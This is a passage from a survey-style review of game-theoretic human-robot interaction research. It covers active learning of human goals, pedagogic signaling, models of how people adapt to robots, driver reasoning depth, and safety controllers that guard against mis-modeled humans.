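| **Information bonus, adapted from Sadigh and colleagues** | 7.0 |
| **Decision points, using only the current state** | 9.5 |
| **Updating the belief and helping with the likeliest recipe** | 11.0 |

The robot with the full method made its last wrong guess about halfway through the meal, earlier than the other robots. A robot that only favoured actions that suit many recipes still predicted the recipe well but wasted steps, while one that only sought changes in its belief predicted poorly. This suggests that the robot with the full method learned mainly by doing the steps that the recipes share, which left the person to do the steps that reveal the recipe.

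The study recruited no participants. The simulated cooks followed correct recipes without mistakes, and the network had trained on the same kind of sequences. In two demonstrations with a real robot arm, one of the researchers played the cook. The full method needed one extra step in one demonstration and three in the other, while the alternatives needed seven to ten.

The competitive setting is a game of hide-and-seek between two wheeled robots. The hider follows one of six to eight routes. The seeker doesn't know which one, and often can't see the hider. The seeker calculates in advance where the routes diverge. It then shows itself to make the hider swerve towards one of these places. Once the seeker has moved out of sight, the hider returns to its route, and the seeker watches which way it goes.

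In four simulated environments, this seeker caught the hider sooner than one that explored at random or one that gave chase whenever the hider was visible. In a laboratory, a researcher steered the hider along each of six routes five times. The seeker needed 27 steps on average to catch the hider, compared with about 51 when it chased and 66 when it explored at random. Neither alternative tried to gather information, so the comparison doesn't show whether decision points work better than other ways of probing.

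### When the person would rather not be read

The hider in this game conceals its destination only by moving out of view. After its fixed evasive move it returns to its route, even at the junction where the seeker most wants to see it. A hider that understood the seeker's method could sometimes take the wrong turn. If it did so 30% of the time, one sighting at a fork between two equally likely routes should raise the seeker's belief in the apparent route only to 0.7. A seeker that still expected the hider to keep to its route would be certain of the apparent route, and wrong 30% of the time. If the hider turned at random, the seeker would learn nothing from seeing which way it went. The hider would have to weigh the benefit of concealment against the length of the detour, as in the games of concealment described earlier.

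The same problem affects the nudge at the crossing. If a cautious driver brakes, the car drives on and he gets 2. If he keeps his speed until the car eases off, and then eases off too, he gets 6. A cautious driver who knows that the nudge is a test should therefore keep going, like an ordinary driver. The car then learns nothing, its belief stays at 0.6, and it eases off as it would have without the nudge. The value of 0.38 holds only if the driver doesn't consider what his reaction will reveal.

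Guarantees for active learning can depend on the same assumption. Bergerault and colleagues, who recommend varying the policy that a player responds to, also prove how fast a leader can learn this way. After $K$ rounds, the leader's loss compared with its best policy shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. No method can improve on this rate in general. In one of their applications, a patrol learns what poachers want by varying its routes. The proof assumes that the follower responds to each policy as a Boltzmann-rational player would if that round were the only one. Poachers who expected the patrol to learn from them could give up some gains now to mislead it.

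### When the person acts as a teacher

A robot may not need to probe a person who wants it to understand them. Dragan compares an expert with a teacher in a small world with two high-reward places. The expert goes straight to the nearer one, so a robot watching may never learn about the other, while the teacher visits both. In her formulas, the expert maximises reward under the true parameters, and the teacher maximises the probability that the robot will infer those parameters.

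A person doing a real task has to balance these aims. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) models a person who cares only about the task but knows that a better-informed robot will help more. The paper calls such a person *pedagogic*, and calls a robot *pragmatic* if it interprets her actions with this in mind, much as a listener considers why a speaker chose one phrase over another. It uses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where both players share a reward that only the person knows. The person is Boltzmann-rational, and the value $Q(x,b,u_H,u_R;\theta)$ of her action includes the help she can expect once the robot has updated its belief $b$. As in the equilibria described earlier, values and beliefs depend on each other, so the solver has to find them together, working backwards from the last step.

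In one example, a person wants soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad. She waits instead of adding spinach. A literal robot assumes she acts as if the robot already knew the recipe, and it does not correct its mistake. A pragmatic robot sees the same wait, reasons that she would have added the spinach if she wanted salad, and switches to soup.

With four recipes and no initial favourite, Fisac and colleagues calculated how often the pair would cook the right meal.

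| Person's rationality | Literal robot, person who doesn't teach | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| **β = 1** | 24% | 29% |
| **β = 2.5** | 38% | 70% |
| **β = 5** | 46% | 97% |
| **Perfectly rational** | 71% | 100% |

These probabilities are computed for modeled people. They also assume that both players use the same convention, though there may be several. For example, if a person can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object, the red button could mean either object. Either convention works if both players expect it. Fisac and colleagues suggest that people would settle on the more natural pairing, but their equations do not select that pairing.

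### One round of best responses

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac start from a literal interpretation and improve it once, which also selects a convention. In their block-building task, two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot each add one more. A low shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The team gains 1 point for each correct block and loses 1 for each wrong one.

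Someone who ignored the robot would always start at the side for the low shape, but could start in either place for the tall one. If the robot's initial belief in the low shape is $b$ and the person places a block at the side, a literal robot's belief rises at most to

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

This stays below 1/2 if $b$ is below 1/3. The robot then puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. It also builds the tall shape if the person starts on top instead, so a person who wants the low shape cannot get it, however rational the robot assumes her to be.

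The improved robot predicts what a person would do if she expected to work with a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. The calculation below uses $b = 0.2$ and a rationality coefficient of 1 for the literal robot.

| Person wants | Expected points if she starts at the side | Expected points if she starts on top |
|---|---|---|
| **Low shape** | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| **Tall shape** | 1.32 | 1.76 |

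Someone who wants the tall shape should place the first block on top, because this leaves the literal robot less uncertain. A block at the side must therefore mean that the person wants the low shape, so the improved robot completes that shape. With a fully rational person, this works for any initial belief that doesn't rule out either shape.

In this task, signaling loses no points, because each shape can still earn full points after the move that identifies it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when every goal has its own signal that loses no points, this single round of reasoning gives an optimal equilibrium for the whole game. Computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals and the number of actions each player has. They tested the method by calculation, without people.

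The signal can depend on a very small preference. With a rationality coefficient of 10 instead of 1, the literal robot almost never makes a mistake, and a person who wants the tall shape gains only about 0.003 points by starting on top. A perfectly rational person would still start there every time, but a real person might not notice the difference.

The proof also depends on the players sharing a reward. Once the robot understands the signal, the pair earns as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. No other pair of strategies can yield more, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. With separate rewards, a change that lowered the team's total could still benefit the player who made it.

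It would then be risky for a robot to interpret every informative action as honest teaching. Suppose the plate game were reversed, so that the person's dislike of carrying was private. Someone willing to carry could bring a single plate, as the robot did, to make the robot take over. A pragmatic robot would have to allow for such imitators, and if there were enough of them, it could learn little from a single plate about what the person wanted.

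## How well do the models describe people, and what if they are wrong?

Many of the simulated people in these studies play the same game that the robot is solving. Real people may not. The models usually make some or all of these assumptions about a person:

- Their reward parameters stay the same throughout.
- They learn about the robot by Bayes' rule.
- They start from a prior that the robot also knows.
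- They reason about the robot to a given depth, or without limit.
- They play the same equilibrium as the robot.

Experiments with people have mostly tested these assumptions one or two at a time.

### Learning one action at a time

Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, study a repeated game with a shared reward, in which only the robot knows the payoffs at first. In each round the robot acts, and the person chooses the response that seems best given what they believe the payoffs are. The person then learns the true payoffs for that robot action with probability $\alpha$, but nothing about the robot's other actions.

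In the experiment, 60 people each cleared a table with a robot arm over three rounds. They didn't know that the robot would knock a bin off the table unless they moved it, or that the robot couldn't lift the far bottle while it was full of water. The payoff was the number of objects that ended up in the bins.

| Robot's action | Person clears cups | Also moves a bin | Also empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
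| **Does nothing** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Picks up the closest bottle** | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Picks up both bottles** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.9 and assumed that people would only clear cups at first. Under this model, a robot should try for both bottles immediately, even though it expects to fail. Its expected total over the three rounds is $0 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 7.56$. Under the alternative model, one failure can teach the person the whole table. A robot using that model starts with the closest bottle, then tries for both, and expects $1 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 8.56$. If people learn about only one action at a time, it will get $1 + 0 + 3.6 = 4.6$.

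Teams with the first robot earned 42% more than teams with the alternative robot when the robot had to infer what people had learned, and 52% more when the experimenter asked people after each round (p < 0.001 for the two comparisons together). The calculation above predicts a gain of 64%. Some people did better than the model allows. When the robot had to infer what people had learned, four of the ten people who worked with the alternative robot emptied the bottle in the second round, before they had seen the robot fail to lift it. Others learned more slowly than the model assumes. After one failure, 73% had learned to empty the bottle, compared with 90% in the model.

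The result is evidence against assuming that people learn everything from one mistake, but not against Bayesian learning. The two faults have different causes, so even a perfect Bayesian could watch the robot hit a bin and learn nothing about how much it can lift.

### Following the robot's lead

An earlier model leaves out the person's beliefs. In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues had people and a simulated robot turn a table to carry it through a door. One direction was better because it let the robot's sensors face the door, but participants did not know this. If the two chose different directions, the table did not move.

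In the model, a person considers the last three steps and switches to the robot's strategy with probability $\alpha$, called their *adaptability*. The robot starts with equal belief in five values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Ignoring a small allowance for random actions, each refusal multiplies its belief in each value by $1-\alpha$. The robot's average estimate of $\alpha$ therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.25 after one refusal and to 0.17 after two. The robot keeps pushing for the better direction if the person seems likely to switch, and otherwise gives way.

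The online experiment had 69 participants, all of whom initially preferred the worse direction. With this robot, 57% ended up using the better direction, compared with 26% with a robot that learned their preference by swapping roles with them (p = 0.036). These rates match 13 and 6 people out of 23, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A third robot always insisted on the better direction, which forced everyone to adapt. Participants rated it less trustworthy than the robot that could give way (p = 0.048), but satisfaction didn't differ significantly.

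A robot with fixed reward parameters could easily have mistaken a participant's first choice for a lasting preference. Some participants who switched gave reasons such as "maybe the robot could not move backwards", which suggests they had changed their minds about the robot and not about what they wanted.

The length of the model's memory also mattered. In a pilot study with 30 people, the model considered only the previous step. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot kept switching directions, like two pedestrians who step aside the same way. The person would return to their original direction just after the robot had used it, so the robot mistook their insistence on that direction for adaptation to the robot.

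### Preconceptions about robots

A common prior is hard to justify if people judge a robot by its appearance. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) reports a user study in which a robot fetches coffee in the rain. An umbrella keeps the robot dry but may make it spill the coffee. Twelve people gave valid responses about a mobile robot and another twelve about a humanoid. The researchers had made the humanoid less likely to spill, but before seeing either robot at work, people expected it to be more likely to.

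| Average answer on a 5-point scale | Mobile robot | Humanoid | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely to spill while using an umbrella** | 2.92 | 3.58 | 0.047 |
| **I care about the robot getting wet** | 2.83 | 3.67 | 0.027 |

Participants then rated demonstrations of the robot's behaviour. Gong and Zhang infer two things from these ratings: the person's reward weights $w$ and their beliefs $\Theta$ about what each action will do. They assume that people rate a robot more highly the closer it comes to what they would expect it to do:

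$$\text{rating} = \gamma_{\max}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid s_i;\, w,\Theta)\Big)^{1/n},$$

where $\gamma_{\max}$ is the top rating and $\pi$ is the policy the person has in mind for the robot's $n$ actions.

The method correctly inferred that people cared more about the humanoid getting wet. A version that assumed people knew the true risk of spilling inferred the opposite. Someone could give using an umbrella a low rating because they don't mind a wet robot or because they expect the coffee to spill. If the method assumes they know a spill is unlikely, it has to attribute the low rating to not minding a wet robot.

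The samples are small, and the evidence for people's true preferences comes from a single question. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that different combinations of rewards and beliefs can explain the same ratings, so the result depends partly on the method's priors. They tested the method more directly in a simulation where a person confused the robot's "up" and "down" actions. The error in the inferred rewards was 12.2 with their method and 26.7 when they ignored the confusion.

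### How deeply people reason

*General Social Agents* (2025) describes a game that economists use to measure depth of reasoning. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for, plus a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other. A level-0 player asks for 20, a level-1 player for 19, a level-2 player for 18, and so on. A mixture of level-0 to level-3 players, plus some who choose at random, best explains the results from three versions of the game. A robot that models everyone as reasoning to the same depth will therefore be wrong about many people.

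Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, let drivers differ in reasoning depth. Their level-0 drivers treat other cars as stationary, and drivers at higher levels are Boltzmann-rational. The method infers each driver's level while it learns the reward functions. The researchers fitted it to 30 recorded merges and tested it on 15 others.

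| Model | Correct predictions of who yields | Average distance from the recorded trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| **Depth inferred for each driver** | 0.93 | 10.86 |
| **Everyone at level 1** | 0.73 | 17.38 |
| **Leader and follower assigned in advance** | 0.60 | 24.02 |

In one merge, the level-1 model predicted that both drivers would yield and get stuck until the merging lane ran out. The leader-follower model fits each driver's response to the other's recorded path, so it also predicted that both would yield.

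The ranking is tentative because it rests on only 15 test merges, and the comparison doesn't include an equilibrium model. The assumed depth of reasoning also changed what drivers seemed to want. Both drivers appeared to care mainly about safety and comfort when everyone was assumed to reason at level 1, but the driver with right of way appeared to care more about progress and comfort when depths were inferred. Tian and colleagues also noticed that drivers may briefly compete to reason more deeply at the start of a merge, so a correctly inferred depth may not stay correct.

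### Nash models and recorded traffic

Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test that does include a Nash model. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* uses recordings from four intersections in Washington, D.C., to compare the Nash game with two versions that have the same cost terms. In the independent version, drivers plan around fixed predictions of the other vehicles. In the cooperative version, everyone minimises the total cost. With parameters fitted separately for each vehicle, the three were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 1.00, 1.03 and 1.05 metres.

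The models differed when they predicted each vehicle's position from its route and the average parameters of other drivers. The table gives the average position error in metres.

| Model | All 819 vehicles | 521 with another vehicle to respond to | 298 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | 7.45 | 7.62 | 7.16 |
| **Independent** | 7.78 | 8.09 | 7.23 |
| **Cooperative** | 7.77 | 8.04 | 7.31 |
| **Inverse reinforcement learning** | 8.38 | 8.55 | 8.10 |
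| **SUMO, a rule-based traffic simulator** | 11.06 | 10.68 | 11.72 |

The Nash model improves most on the independent and cooperative versions when drivers have someone to respond to, which supports the idea that drivers anticipate each other while pursuing their own goals. But that improvement is only about 5%, and on a separate set of 96 vehicles, the five models did not differ significantly in position error once they were given each vehicle's final position. The drivers in the Nash model also know each other's cost functions, so the comparison doesn't test how people learn about private objectives. Khakpour and colleagues treat the equilibrium as a way to calculate what happens and don't claim that drivers solve games.

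The evidence on leader-follower models is more indirect. Li and colleagues found a stable order in traffic data that fits such models, but they stress that timing alone is not enough to infer drivers' objectives or to establish that the drivers are in equilibrium.

Drivers may also care about each other. Psychologists describe this with *social value orientation*, which *RACE-SM* (2024) defines as an angle $\varphi$ between concern for oneself and concern for others. A common way to use it in a reward function is

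$$r = \cos(\varphi)\, r_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\, r_{\text{other}}.$$

Schwarting and colleagues used this idea in 2019 in a game-theoretic planner that estimates other drivers' intentions. With the original payoffs at the crossing, an ordinary western driver whose angle is above 14 degrees always eases off, just as a cautious driver does, but for a different reason. The controller in *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (2023) estimates such traits during an encounter, and it completed all 75 test merges based on recorded highway traffic. These tests show that the controller can merge, but not that the traits describe real drivers correctly.

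### How a wrong model becomes certain

*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that even models of limited rationality may miss distraction, confusion and rule-breaking. Bayes' rule doesn't correct for such omissions, because it only compares the types included in the model. Even if none of them is right, the belief usually settles on the one that fits the observed behavior best.

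Suppose the car models the driver as either hurried or patient, as in the section on inference, with $\beta = 1$, but the real driver is looking at a phone and goes or waits at random. One "go" and one "wait" together have probability 0.105 for a hurried driver and 0.197 for a patient one. After five of each, the car's belief that the driver is patient rises from 0.5 to 0.96, and more data strengthens this false belief, which reaches 0.998 after ten of each. The car is then almost certain that the driver would rather wait, but he will go half the time.

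If the list also includes a driver who acts at random, and all three types start out equally likely, the belief in the random type rises to 0.76 after five of each action and 0.92 after ten of each.

A model that fits past behaviour well can still fail in an emergency. The vehicles that Khakpour and colleagues studied rarely came close to each other, so the researchers could learn almost nothing from the recordings about how strongly drivers avoid conflicts. In simulations of 93 much tighter encounters, raising the weight on avoiding conflicts from 10 to 1,000 reduced the share that ended in a collision from 48% to 12%. The researchers recommend choosing this weight to meet safety targets instead of estimating it from ordinary driving.

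### Guarding against more when the model fits badly

As described earlier, the safety method that Tian and colleagues developed in 2021 treats a low $\beta$ as a sign that the model fits badly. The robot averages its predictions over its joint belief about $\beta$ and the person's role,

$$P(\mathbf{u}_H \mid x,\mathbf{u}_R) = \sum_{\text{role},\,\beta} b(\text{role},\beta)\; P(\mathbf{u}_H \mid x,\mathbf{u}_R;\,\text{role},\beta),$$

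and discards any sequence of human actions whose probability is 0.001 or less. The most extreme steering and acceleration in the remaining sequences set the limits of what the robot guards against.

A safety controller then treats the person as an opponent who could do anything within these limits. It calculates the positions and speeds from which the robot might be unable to avoid a collision, and takes over from the normal planner when the robot reaches the edge of this unsafe region. The better the model fits, the narrower the limits and the closer the robot can drive to the other car.

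The researchers tested this with simulated drivers, using 20 encounters for each combination of driver and road. The table shows how often the safety controller took over.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, guarding against everything | Roundabout, adaptive limits | Highway, guarding against everything | Highway, adaptive limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Follows the model** | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
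| **Follows it with errors** | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| **Distracted, with constant controls** | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

None of these encounters ended in a collision. Adaptive limits raised the robot's reward by 28% at the roundabout and 24% on the highway when drivers followed the model. The reward barely rose with distracted drivers, because the robot had to be nearly as cautious as before.

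When the researchers removed $\beta$ but still inferred the role, 25% of encounters with distracted drivers at the roundabout ended in collisions. When they kept $\beta$ but removed the game, the robot never collided but took over about as often as if it had guarded against everything. Its model predicted that drivers would ignore the robot, so it treated their normal responses as unpredictability.

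Twenty encounters without a collision are encouraging, but they are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%. The simulated drivers were also distracted throughout, which gave the robot time to notice. The robot would have much less time if someone drove as predicted and then looked down at the last moment.

The method was also more cautious than real drivers in 200 recorded interactions. It classed fewer of them as unsafe than full protection did, but these still included some that people had completed. It was more cautious than human drivers even when the limits on each driver's assumed actions were based on what that driver did next. This is partly because the controller assumes that the driver could take the most extreme of these actions at any moment, and in the worst possible way.

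### When both players expect a different equilibrium

A driver can also seem irrational just because he expects a different equilibrium. Suppose both drivers at the crossing expect to go first. The western driver drives on, which is his best response to what he expects. If the southern car assumes he knows that it will drive on too, his action looks like a mistake that loses him 2 points. Such a mistake has probability 0.12 if $\beta$ is 1 and 0.45 if $\beta$ is 0.1. If the southern car considered both values equally likely beforehand, it now assigns probability 0.79 to the lower one.

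The car may then become more cautious, which is sensible, but it has misunderstood a driver who could be quite predictable. Inferring the driver's role helps here, because a leader would drive on. But the role isn't always enough. If two people are walking straight towards each other, you can't predict from who leads whether they will pass on the left or the right.

Peters and colleagues address this by inferring the equilibrium itself. Besides the planning test described earlier, they ran a test in which the robot only watched three simulated players and predicted their paths. Inferring the equilibrium greatly reduced the error in the middle of the predicted paths, where the players had to get past each other. It made little difference at either end, because the robot already knew where everyone was and where they were going.

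This inference can also make up for an incomplete model of what people want. If the model treats both sides as equally good but local custom favours the right, the robot can still detect that people are passing on the right, even though the model has no parameter for the custom. However, the robot can only recognise an equilibrium that its solver has found. It also needs enough time to plan. With five players, each planning step took 3.2 seconds on average, but the players moved in steps of a tenth of a second.

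Peters and colleagues assume that only the robot adapts its choice of equilibrium, but the bin-and-bottle and table-turning experiments show that people adapt to robots too. If the person and the robot each adjust to what the other has just done, they can keep switching back and forth, as happened in the pilot study with the table.
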